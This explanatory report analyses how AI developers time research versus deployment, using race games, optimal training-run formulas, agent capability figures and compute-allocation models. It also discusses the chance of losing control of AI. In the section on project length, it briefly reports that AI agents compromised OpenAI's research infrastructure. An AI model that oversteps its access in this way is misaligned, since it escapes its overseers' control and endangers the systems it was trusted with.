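# Long research or early deployment: timing decisions in the strategic competition over AI

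## What is the choice between long research and early deployment?

A developer of advanced AI, whether a company, a state or a military programme, has a limited supply of compute (the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI systems), so compute used for deployment is not available for research. Deployment means putting a system to use outside the group that built it, and it immediately brings a company revenue or gives an armed force a tool it can use. Long-horizon research produces results only after months or years. In 2026, a growing share of it is done by AI agents, which are programs that carry out long chains of steps with little human help. The developer has to decide how much to give up now for research results later, given that its rivals will keep improving in the meantime.

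Suppose a lab (the usual word for a company at the frontier) cannot get more compute this year, while a rival releases a better model every three months. The lab can use its chips to serve customers with its current model, to run agents that work on a new training method for twelve months, or to do safety work, such as testing whether its models behave as intended in situations nobody planned for.

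The research group Epoch AI combines many capability tests into a single index, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Suppose the rival follows that trend, the two start level, and the lab puts everything into its twelve-month project. The lab trails by 3.5 points after three months, by 7 after six and by 10.5 after nine. If the project yields 12 points, the lab ends the year 2 points behind, having sold an ageing model throughout. If it yields 20, the lab ends the year 6 points ahead, provided it still has the money and customers to use that lead. The lab doesn't know at the start how much the project will yield, and a longer project gives the field more time to advance.

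### Project length and deployment date

The lab in this example must decide how long a project to start and how soon to deploy the results, and people often confuse these two decisions. A lab can start a two-year project and release by-products every quarter, or finish a project in six weeks and keep the result in-house for a year. The deployment lag is the time between having a capability internally and deploying it.

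Arguments about project length do not carry over to deployment. If the field moves fast, that is a reason to avoid projects it will overtake, but not in itself a reason to release a finished model before testing it. If hasty release is dangerous, that is a reason to lengthen the lag between finishing a model and releasing it, but not to choose longer projects. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that a longer lag also makes a firm more tempted to break a mutual slowdown, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

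In the summer of 2026, OpenAI delayed work on models it planned to deploy while continuing other research. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in July the company discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, but other research continued. In August it found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it moved Astra work into more secure environments. Over the next week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by 59.2%. The chips allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

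So OpenAI lost some Astra research to the restriction, but its total use of chips fell very little. One week at one company is weak evidence, but it is reasonable to expect the same elsewhere, because compute is valuable and flexible, and a developer that holds one system back will look for the next best use. Delay therefore sacrifices less than it seems to, and a developer can slow one project without slowing much overall.

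### What each player counts as winning

Labs, states and militaries all face the timing problem, but they have different goals. Fudenberg and Koh treat labs as profit-seekers. A lab's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, and a disaster matters to the lab only because it ends the profits. This assumption is deliberately harsh, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that a lab that also cared about harm to other people would find it easier to hold back.

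States care about survival, prosperity and their position among other states. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states competing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. A state can win safely, or it can lose safely, in which case the rival gains supremacy but the loser survives and may share some of the benefits. The third possible outcome is that a system escapes control and ruins both states. A lab has no real equivalent of the safe loss, or at least has less to fear from it, because a company that comes second in a growing market can still do very well.

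A military faces a narrower test than a lab, because its forces must deter or defeat an adversary on a date the adversary may choose. In a war this year, a mediocre system already in service may be worth a good deal, unless it fails in use, while a much better system due next year is worth nothing. A lab that skips a product cycle loses some revenue, whereas the same delay does a military no harm if peace holds but possibly enormous harm if war breaks out.

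### The basic terms

A *lead* is how many months earlier one developer reaches a given capability than its nearest rival. A *capability gap* is how much better the leader's system is than the rival's on a given day. If capability grows by 14 index points a year, a three-month lead produces a gap of 3.5 points. If the whole field doubles its speed, the same lead produces a gap of 7 points. A leader can therefore pull further ahead in capability without gaining any time on its rival.

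A *first-mover advantage* is a benefit of arriving first that a later arrival cannot get by being equally good. If a hospital chain signs a five-year contract with the first lab whose model can read its scans, a lab that releases an equally good model six months later earns nothing from that chain until the contract ends. Roussel and colleagues put the winner's advantage on a scale from 0 (no advantage) to 1 (the winner takes all).

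The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. With a hazard rate of 2% a month, the chance of getting through a year without a disaster is 0.98 to the twelfth power, or about 78.5%, so the chance of a disaster within the year is about 21.5%. This is a little less than twelve times 2%, because each month's 2% applies only if no disaster has happened before then. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard rate depends on how far the most capable system is ahead of safety work. The danger continues during a pause until safety work catches up, because the system that is too far ahead still exists.

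The *discount rate* is the rate at which a player values later gains less than earlier ones. A patient player has a low rate. To a lab with a discount rate of 10% a year, 110 next year is worth 100 today. Hazard and impatience reduce the value of a distant payoff in the same way, and their effects multiply. Suppose the lab can have 100 now by deploying, or 150 in a year by finishing its research first. At a 10% discount rate, the 150 is worth 136 today, so waiting is clearly better. A 2% monthly hazard of a disaster that would wipe out the payoff lowers that value to 107. If the discount rate also rises to 20%, the value falls to 98, and the lab should deploy now.

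An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Roussel and colleagues explain it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than alone at their favourite. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and when there are two, we can't predict from the theory alone which one the players will reach.

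### Two small games

Suppose two labs, A and B, compete in a market, and each can either wait, finishing its safety work before it deploys, or hurry. If both wait, each sells a well-tested product and earns 6. If only one hurries, it takes most of the market and earns 8, while the other earns 1. If both hurry, they share the market as they would if both waited, but with worse products, and earn 3 each. These numbers are invented, and only their order matters. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

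| | B waits | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| A hurries | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

Lab A does better by hurrying whether B waits (8 against 6) or hurries (3 against 1), and the same is true for B. Both therefore hurry and earn 3, although both would prefer the outcome in which both wait. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and its only equilibrium is for both to hurry. Neither lab has made a mistake, and A would hurry even if it were certain that B would wait.

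The second game is the same as the first, except that if one or both labs hurry deployment, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that destroys both labs' profits. This halves each lab's average payoff whenever at least one lab hurries.

| | B waits | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 6, 6 | 0.5, 4 |
| A hurries | 4, 0.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |

A now does better by waiting if B waits (6 against 4), but still does better by hurrying if B hurries (1.5 against 0.5). Both waiting and both hurrying are therefore equilibria. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, because what each lab should do depends on what it expects the other to do. With these payoffs, A should wait if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that B will wait.

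The first game gives way to the second when the chance of disaster passes 25%, because hurrying alone is then no longer worth more than 6. Even just past that point, A needs a lot of confidence in B before waiting makes sense. At a 30% chance of disaster, A must be about 78% sure that B will wait. In the prisoner's dilemma no level of confidence is enough, so inspections or promises that only reassure A about B's intentions achieve nothing, and the payoffs themselves have to change.

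People who favour racing usually treat it as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents this view as a payoff matrix and then disputes it, arguing that racing raises several risks and makes the opponent more likely to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the dangers of superintelligence turn a race between states into a trust dilemma. Roussel and colleagues' model allows for both games. When two states are nearly level and neither fears loss of control very much, racing is the only equilibrium, which they call "Preemption". As the states see losing control as more harmful, a region called "Trust" appears, in which each state pauses if the other does.

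There may also be no dilemma. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both develop unsafely earn 2 each per round, while two who both develop safely earn 1 each. As long as nothing goes wrong, hurrying is better for each player and for both together. Over a whole game, two players who are always safe can expect to earn 59 each. Two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding a disaster of their own making. The safe pair does better only if the chance of disaster exceeds about 13%.

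Much of the disagreement about racing is therefore about how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be, which nobody has measured. Roussel and colleagues use expert surveys to set the chance at 15% for a state that races. That is reasonable in a model, but opinion surveys are not evidence of which game the states are actually playing.

The players' public statements also do little to show whether they are in a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily at the same time as the company described how AI was speeding up its research. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also argued that September for pacing, which means holding the growth of capabilities to the speed at which safety work advances, and the heads of several rival labs voiced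 support. We should expect such statements in a trust dilemma before trust exists, but also in a prisoner's dilemma, where every player sincerely prefers mutual waiting to mutual hurrying and hurries anyway.

### How far AI agents can carry long research in late 2026

The lab in the opening example planned to leave its agents working for a year. In late 2026, that is still some way beyond what agents can do unaided. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

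EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's November figures on how often the agents complete tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share completed unaided rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents during those months, so better agents may not account for all of the rise. Success also varied widely by type of task. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of attempts to monitor training runs for problems, but at only 25% of attempts to write the code that serves models to users.

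An agent that fails half the time can still be very useful if failure does little harm and someone notices it. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers each ran an average of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per day, and that most of them regularly had four or more agents running at once. The median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000 per researcher, a rough indication of the sales a lab might forgo by keeping the compute for itself, if it could find buyers.

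The best evidence on whether all this activity speeds up progress comes from a different lab. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, guesses that an acceleration of this size would require the researchers themselves to work roughly ten times faster. Outsiders cannot check much of METR's result because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

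On a year-long project, the weak point of AI agents is sustained work. METR tested this in mid-2026 on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where human contributors needed very roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. Agents gave better value than people on small budgets but worse value on larger ones, and even the best models tested fell behind at about $3,000. Labs have released stronger models since, so that threshold has probably moved. But agents that find the easy improvements quickly and then stall are poorly suited to working alone for a year. People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and the researchers it interviewed still complained about the agents' judgment.

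A lab that starts a twelve-month project in December 2026 is therefore planning a long series of short tasks, with people choosing each next task and catching failures. The agents that do the later tasks will be better than those that do the first, which makes the project more attractive but also gives the lab a reason to start it later.

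## When is a slow project overtaken by one that starts later?

How long a lab should put off a project depends on how fast its tools are improving and how long the project would take with its current tools. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, astronomers at the University of Arizona, worked out the basic calculation in a light-hearted 1999 paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. They asked whether a scientist with a fixed budget and a very long calculation should buy a computer now or wait for a better one, assuming that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months.

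Suppose the calculation would take N months on today's best machine. If the scientist waits s months, the new machine is 2^(s/18) times as fast, so the calculation finishes s + N/2^(s/18) months from now. Waiting one month delays the start by a month, but the machine is then almost 4% faster, which shortens the run by about N/26 months. Waiting therefore gets the result sooner only if N is more than about 26 (exactly, 18/ln 2).

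A 20-month calculation should start at once, because waiting six months would cut the run to just under 16 months but delay the finish by almost two months. After a year's wait, a 41-month calculation takes 26 months and finishes about three months earlier than if it had started at once. For an 80-month calculation, the best wait is 29 months, which also reduces the run to 26 months and saves about two years overall. The rule is to wait until the calculation would take 26 months or less, then start.

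Starships pose the same problem, since a faster ship that leaves later may overtake one launched today. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller, 2017) describes a calculation that Kennedy published in 2006. If top speeds grow by 1.4% a year, the earliest possible arrival at Barnard's Star, six light years away, is 712 years after 2006, including the wait before launch. Heller measured faster growth, 4.72% a year, from a steam locomotive of 1804 to the Voyager 1 probe. At that rate speeds double every 15 years, and waiting leads to an earlier arrival only if the journey would now take more than about 22 years. At Kennedy's rate the threshold is about 72 years. The formula is simple and reliable, but the growth rate is a guess about the future.

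### The best length for a training run

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) considers a lab that wants to finish a run by a given date and must choose when to start. The lab buys its chips when it starts and keeps them until the end. If it starts later, it gets better chips but has less time to use them.

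Let H(S) be the computation per year that a dollar's worth of chips can do if the lab buys them at S. It grows at a continuous rate g, so H(S) = H₀e^(gS). The computation the lab gets for each dollar by the deadline is

H(S) × (T − S).

To find the best starting date, differentiate with respect to S. The result is gH(S)(T − S) − H(S), or H(S) × [g(T − S) − 1]. This is zero when

T − S = 1/g.

The lab gains by starting later if the planned run is longer than 1/g, and loses if it is shorter. With a doubling every 18 months, g is 0.693/18 a month and 1/g is 26 months, the same threshold the astronomers found.

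Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the computation a dollar could buy was doubling every 2.46 years, which makes g equal to 0.281 a year and the best training run about 3.6 years long. But a lab that waits also gets better training methods. The effects of the two improvements multiply, so their growth rates add. A 44-fold improvement in algorithms over seven years is a growth rate of 0.541 a year, which brings the total to 0.822 and shortens the best run to 1.2 years.

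In 2025, Epoch AI redid the calculation with newer data. Each year, better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result to a third, and better hardware was providing 1.35 times as much compute per dollar. The natural logarithms of 3 and 1.35 are 1.10 and 0.30, so g is 1.40 and 1/g is 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Training time for leading language models had been growing by a factor of about 1.4 each year, and on that trend it would reach the limit around May 2027, give or take a couple of years.

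Software progress may be even faster. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. If hardware progress stayed the same, that tenfold rate would shorten the optimal run to 4.6 months.

| What improves while the lab waits | Growth rate g, per year | Best length, 1/g |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, 2022 estimate | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
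| Hardware and software, 2022 estimates | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and software, 2025 estimates | 1.40 | 8.6 months |
| Hardware and software, 2026 guess for software | 2.60 | 4.6 months |

The last row probably overstates what a lab gains by waiting. A few changes, such as the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models), save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Some of the measured progress may therefore come from labs using old ideas at larger scale. A lab that already has those ideas can get the savings by training a bigger model today.

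### Adding chips during the run

The formula assumes that the lab cannot add chips once the run has started. This assumption mattered a lot in 2022, because training budgets were growing at a rate of 1.03 a year, much faster than chips were improving. A lab limited to the chips it bought at the start had a strong reason to wait for more money, and the best run was only 6.5 months long when budget growth was included.

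A lab that can add chips during a training run has no reason to delay the start until its budget grows, because it can spend next year's budget on next year's chips for a run already under way. If only hardware and budgets are growing, the best run length goes back up to 3.6 years.

But a lab fixes much of its training method at the start of a run, and Sevilla and colleagues assume that it cannot change the method later. Chips added in month eight still run the method from month zero. The faster the budget grows, the more of the run's compute arrives late and uses an outdated method. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added an analysis of this case by Sebastian DeLorenzo. It put the best length for a training run at 10.2 months, whereas they had previously given 1.2 years as the limit for labs that can upgrade their chips.

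This also affects the 2025 estimate, which Epoch AI made without including growing budgets, partly because labs can add new chips mid-run. But if the method is fixed, a growing budget still shortens the best run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports that OpenAI's total spending on compute is tripling each year. If a lab's training budget grows that fast, DeLorenzo's formula with the 2025 hardware and software rates gives a best run of about 6.6 months, two months less than the published figure.

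GPT-4.5 is a good example of a large model overtaken by a change of method. OpenAI probably used more compute to train it than to train GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 and did better on many useful tasks. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to advances in post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on huge amounts of text. By its rough figures, GPT-4.5 cost about $200 million in initial training and $2 million in post-training. With the new techniques, $20 million of initial training and the same $2 million of post-training could match that performance. OpenAI also had to pay for the experiments that made the techniques work, so it saved less on development as a whole, if it saved anything.

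### Do labs have to obey the formula?

Sevilla and colleagues argue that the formula for the best training length still applies even though labs do not usually work to a fixed deadline and many would happily wait a few more months for a better model. Many labs start runs at different times, so in any given quarter the model trained with the most compute will come from a lab whose run was close to the best length. Labs that train for much longer or much shorter will be outclassed, whether or not they know the formula.

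Past training runs give little evidence that labs make this trade-off. In a set of 95 runs with usable data, the chips were on average two and a half years out of date, which roughly halved the compute per dollar. If labs were trading better chips against more time, the longer runs in a given year should have used worse chips, and in general they did not. One reason is that new chips come out only every year or two, so a lab that waits three months usually gets the same chip. The longest run in the set took six months, which is consistent with most versions of the limit, but also with labs stopping because they wanted something to sell.

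Waiting has not always brought cheaper compute either. In the spring of 2026, customers were renewing rental contracts for Nvidia's H100 chip at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, and half the providers SemiAnalysis surveyed for *The Great GPU Shortage* had sold out. Sevilla and colleagues had expected labs that rent to wait until just before their deadline and then train briefly on a huge number of chips, which is a bad plan in a shortage. If hardware stopped getting cheaper, the 2025 limit would rise from 8.6 to 10.9 months.

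The reply about outclassed labs could still hold, because it concerns which labs come out ahead, not how they plan. But it requires a large penalty for missing the best run length, and near that length the penalty is small. By the same formula, a run half as long as the best one gets 82% as much effective compute per dollar, and a run twice as long gets 74%. At 2025 rates of progress, a lab could make up either loss by starting the same run less than three months later. A three-year run, however, would get only about a sixth as much effective compute per dollar as an 8.6-month run that ended on the same day. Competition therefore probably rules out training runs of several years, but it gives a lab little reason to choose between five months and twelve.

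Within that range, the decision depends on other pressures. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller model because competition left it no time to apply the new techniques to a larger one. A lab in that position is reacting to its competitors' timing, which the formula does not include.

### From a training run to a research programme

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final training run's share of that spending at about 10% for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12% and 23% for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to uses such as experiments, generating training data and models that the companies never released. So even if the 1/g formula is right, it directly covers perhaps a tenth to a quarter of the spending.

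OpenAI's work on the video game Dota 2 shows that a later training run can be far more efficient than an earlier one and still depend on its lessons. The company kept one long training run going while it changed the game's rules and the model's design, using methods it called "surgery" to carry the partly trained model across each change. It then trained a new system, Rerun, from scratch with the final set-up. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that Rerun took two months and about 20% of the resources of the original run. OpenAI could not have trained Rerun without the long run, because the final set-up was based on what the company had learned from it.

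A research programme run by AI agents resembles the long Dota run. When a better model arrives, the lab can give it the old model's notes and code and carry on. Suppose agents do twice as much research per dollar every six months, and a lab spends the same amount each month on a year-long programme. If it never upgrades its agents, it gets one year's worth of work at today's pace. If it upgrades them continuously, it gets about 2.2 years' worth. If it waits six months and then runs continuously upgraded agents for the other six, it gets about 1.4 years' worth.

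So with upgrades, the lab that starts first always has more done by the deadline, and there is no length beyond which it would have done better to wait. But the early work is expensive. In this example the first six months take half the money and produce a third of the work. The lab has to ask whether that third is worth the price, given what else the compute could earn or do in the meantime. If later experiments build on the early results, it may well be. (If the research also speeds up the lab's own future research, the case for starting early is stronger still.)

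This depends on what kind of work the lab does first. Half-trained models lose their value when methods change, and software loses its value if next year's agents could write it in an afternoon. Data, tests, records of failed experiments and a clear idea of what to try next hold their value much better. A finished model can also stay useful longer than the formula suggests. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months all its gains came from further training. But OpenAI may not have wanted to keep GPT-4o for so long, since SemiAnalysis also says the company was having problems with pretraining.

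Safety researchers have argued about how useful unfinished work will be later. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir_Nesov (2025) claims that even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda is useful, because people can later use it to direct capable AI systems. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to study. It would therefore be reasonable to work now on theory that humans alone could not make practical for decades.

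Several people who replied to the post were less sure. Charbel-Raphaël guessed that short timelines still make long-horizon research about ten times less useful, because researchers could spend that time on the safety of existing systems, and because a flawed agenda might entrench bad ideas. Nikola Jurkovic accepted the basic argument but concluded that projects that need a lot of engineering should wait until engineering is cheap. He also pointed out that an agenda is worthless if nobody tells the agents to pursue it.

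Jurkovic's advice fits the arithmetic well. The results of a few weeks spent working out what to study should last, whereas a year of building tools by hand is the kind of work that a later project overtakes. But work that has to take a long time however good the tools are should begin at once. Another reply gave the example of research on ageing. Much of it consists of collecting data about very slow processes, and better AI next year cannot collect this year's data.

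### Why have longer tasks not slowed training?

All these calculations take the rate of progress as given, but there was a good argument that it would fall. Reinforcement learning usually scores a model only at the end of a task, so as tasks get longer, a lab has to use more computation before it finds out whether an attempt worked. Patel (2026) made this argument in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, and added that labs had already multiplied their reinforcement learning compute many times over and could not immediately do so again. He offered a prize for the best explanation of why progress had stayed fast anyway.

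In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much a model can learn per token (a word or part of a word). During most of its initial training, it can learn about three bits from each token. From a task it can only pass or fail, it learns at most one bit, however many tokens it has to produce first. That meant less than one bit per 10,000 tokens for long reasoning problems, and Ord guessed less than one bit per million for software tasks that would take a person an hour and a half. The rate would be even lower for a month-long project.

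Yet Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. One of those measures is METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that AI can complete half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of around seven months for 2019 to 2025. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the recent doubling time at about three and a half months.

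Part of the explanation is that labs began with very little reinforcement learning. Until late 2024, most language models got about a hundred times as much initial training as post-training, so a lab could increase post-training tenfold with little effect on its total costs, even if the models learned inefficiently. This growth has to end when post-training becomes a large share of the total, and in September 2025 Epoch AI thought it could not last much more than another year. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* expected it to be a one-time gain, worth less than a year of normal progress.

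More than a year later, METR still found unusually fast progress in its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic. The small starting point probably mattered in 2025, but it doesn't seem enough to explain the pace in 2026.

Training an agent on long tasks may not require long waits for feedback. In *Depth Before Breadth*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) start an agent near the end of a task, at a point taken from a successful attempt, so that it needs only a few actions to finish. As the agent improves, they move the starting point earlier. They also reward it separately for reaching a position from which it can usually finish, and for finishing from there. *Environments as Scaffold* (2026) instead changes the training environment to give the agent richer feedback during the task. If methods like these work at scale, Ord's limit of one bit per task applies only to the crudest form of training. Ord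 himself noted that scores for partial success could give a model more to learn from. It is unknown whether the leading labs use these particular methods.

Labs may also have wasted so much compute before that they had plenty of room to improve. Goedecke, in *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, cites a story that OpenAI's first GPT-4 training run added up many small numbers in too imprecise a format. Fixing a mistake like that could outweigh a lot of inefficiency elsewhere. Goedecke also suspects that practice on long tasks taught models to keep going where they used to give up, which would make them much more useful without making them more intelligent. *Why is AI still scaling?* (2026) attributes most of the progress to better initial training and better data, and some to well-designed coding tools. Outsiders can't easily test these explanations because labs do not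 publish the figures needed to tell them apart.

Ord's explanation is that reinforcement learning makes models much better at what they practise and does little for anything else. Some evidence supports this. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. The fourth, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

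If Ord is right, the best time to start a project differs from field to field. A lab working on a problem whose answers a computer can check should expect much better tools within months, and should be wary of any long project it cannot upgrade along the way. Where good feedback is slow or expensive, the tools will probably improve more slowly too. If they improve by only 50% a year, 1/g is about two and a half years, so a lab has no reason to delay a two-year project.

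## Should a lab sell its best models or keep them for its own research?

A lab that starts a long project still has to decide how much compute to leave for customers and which model to offer them. These decisions are separate. A lab can devote plenty of compute to customers but offer them only last year's model, or it can release its best model but ration it so tightly that most of its chips stay in research.

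### What each use of compute returns

Selling its best models brings a lab money at once. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI took in $6 billion between August and December 2025, while GPT-5 was its main model, and spent $4 billion on inference (running finished models for users). That left $2 billion, from which OpenAI still had to pay its staff and its researchers' compute bills.

| Company and period | Research compute | Inference compute | Revenue |
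|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | $53 million |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | $27 million |

All three spent more on research than on serving customers, and Z.ai spent 20 times as much. OpenAI has shifted toward serving customers as its audience has grown. In 2024 it spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI, and in 2025 it divided its compute about evenly between research and inference.

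Anthropic's sales became far more profitable in 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts its revenue for the first half of the year at $16.3 billion. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) calculates from the same filing, which Anthropic made for its public share offering, that at most 27% of its compute spending went on paying customers. If both figures use the same accounts, those customers used no more than $2.4 billion of compute and paid almost $7 for each dollar of it.

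Despite that markup, Anthropic keeps a lot of compute for other uses. It states in the filing that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity, so it could probably have sold more. Gan infers that Anthropic values a unit of research compute more than the revenue it would earn by selling that unit. That is probably right, but the $7 is an average, and the next customer might pay much less.

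Anthropic holds compute back because it expects its models to speed up its own research. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the core of the company's business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. A company selling shares has reason to make its research sound indispensable, but Anthropic's spending is consistent with the claim. Keeping a model in-house also prevents rivals from learning what it can do and from using its outputs.

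Customers find faults and uses that a lab's own staff would miss, and their payments reassure investors. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, treats a lab's internal use of its models as a fourth market alongside businesses, consumers and governments. Its *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) argues that businesses and governments tend to be cautious buyers, so selling to them gives a lab a commercial reason to make its models safe and secure. A lab that uses a model only internally does not face this pressure from buyers.

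Sales also pay for compute that labs have already promised to buy. Anthropic's commitments come to up to $567 billion according to its filing (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), or roughly $800 billion according to Mowshowitz. Its customers, however, can leave at any time (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The company had $131 billion on hand in October, so it could survive a bad year, but it cannot meet these commitments without enormous sales.

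### Who should give up compute for safety work?

A lab can take compute for safety research from customers or from capability research, which makes models more powerful. Gan compares the two sources in a mathematical model. In the reference case, capability research gets 50% of compute, safety research 5% and customers 45%. Total compute doubles every six months, and the lab takes 18 months to get from a system that automates coding to one that outperforms top human experts. In this case, the chance that people permanently lose control of AI along the way is 75%. A regulator wants to reduce that chance without harming customers too much.

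If customers give up the compute, capability research continues at full speed. Gan assumes that the value of services grows with the square root of their quantity, so customers lose their least valuable uses first. Cutting their share from 45% to 35.2% removes 22% of their compute but only 11.5% of the value, because the square root of 35.2/45 is about 0.885. Safety research then gets 14.8% of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57.7%.

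If the compute comes from capability research, progress slows. Research speed also scales with the square root of compute, so a lab that halves its research share still works at 71% of its former speed. It finishes 4.1 months late, rather than the 7.5 months it would be without growth in compute, because more of its work happens after the supply of chips has grown. The delay gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, but the lab also spends longer at each dangerous level. In Gan's baseline, the benefit of the extra preparation time outweighs the harm from the longer exposure, and a unit of compute taken from capability research removes 25% more hazard than one taken from customers.

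This delay still hurts customers, who wait longer both for better models and for the compute that capability research will release when it is finished. If they could use all of that compute, they would lose more from the delay than from giving up some services now. If they couldn't use it, slowing research would hurt them less. Customers break even when they can use 63.5% of all compute once the research is finished.

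| Source of the extra safety compute | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Chance of catastrophe | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference case) | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% | none |
| Customers | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% | none |
| Capability research, if customers cannot use the compute it frees | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 54.8% | 1.2 months |

The timing of safety work matters more than whose compute it uses. If the lab puts more than a third of all its compute into safety at the start and returns to 5% by the halfway point, the chance of catastrophe falls to 51%, while customers give up the same value of services. Early safety knowledge protects against everything that comes later, and early compute is worth less to customers because the models are weaker.

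Most of these numbers are assumptions. Gan chose the 50/5/45 split, the square roots and a tenfold rise in research speed over the period. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the 75% to 40%, another figure from that example. The model therefore provides no evidence about how much safety research helps, because that effect is one of its inputs.

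The result about where extra safety compute should come from depends less on those judgements. Replacing 75% with 25% leaves the break-even point at 63.5%. It does depend on how much compute already goes to capability research. If that share is above the break-even point, taking compute from capability research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, whatever customers could use later. Gan applies this to Anthropic, where at least 73% of compute spending in early 2026 went on something other than paying customers, and concludes that extra safety compute there should come from capability research. But that 73% includes free users and the company's everyday internal use, so the true research share could be below the break-even point.

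A lab deciding for itself would also have to consider things that Gan leaves out. The lab in the model earns no profit, and its rivals appear only as a rule that no milestone may slip by more than a year. (Gan analyses competing labs in a separate paper.)

### What labs have said and done

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) planned to sell nothing until it had built a superintelligence, its only intended product, to avoid the distraction of regular releases. Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024. According to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, investors valued SSI at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no revenue or product. So investors will sometimes finance a lab without customers, at least if they trust its founder.

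Sutskever sounded less committed to the plan when Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in November 2025. He still saw the appeal of staying out of the daily competition for customers, but he said a lab might release something sooner because superintelligence might take a long time and because it is valuable for powerful AI to be out in the world where people can see what it does. He added that even a lab aiming straight for superintelligence would release it gradually.

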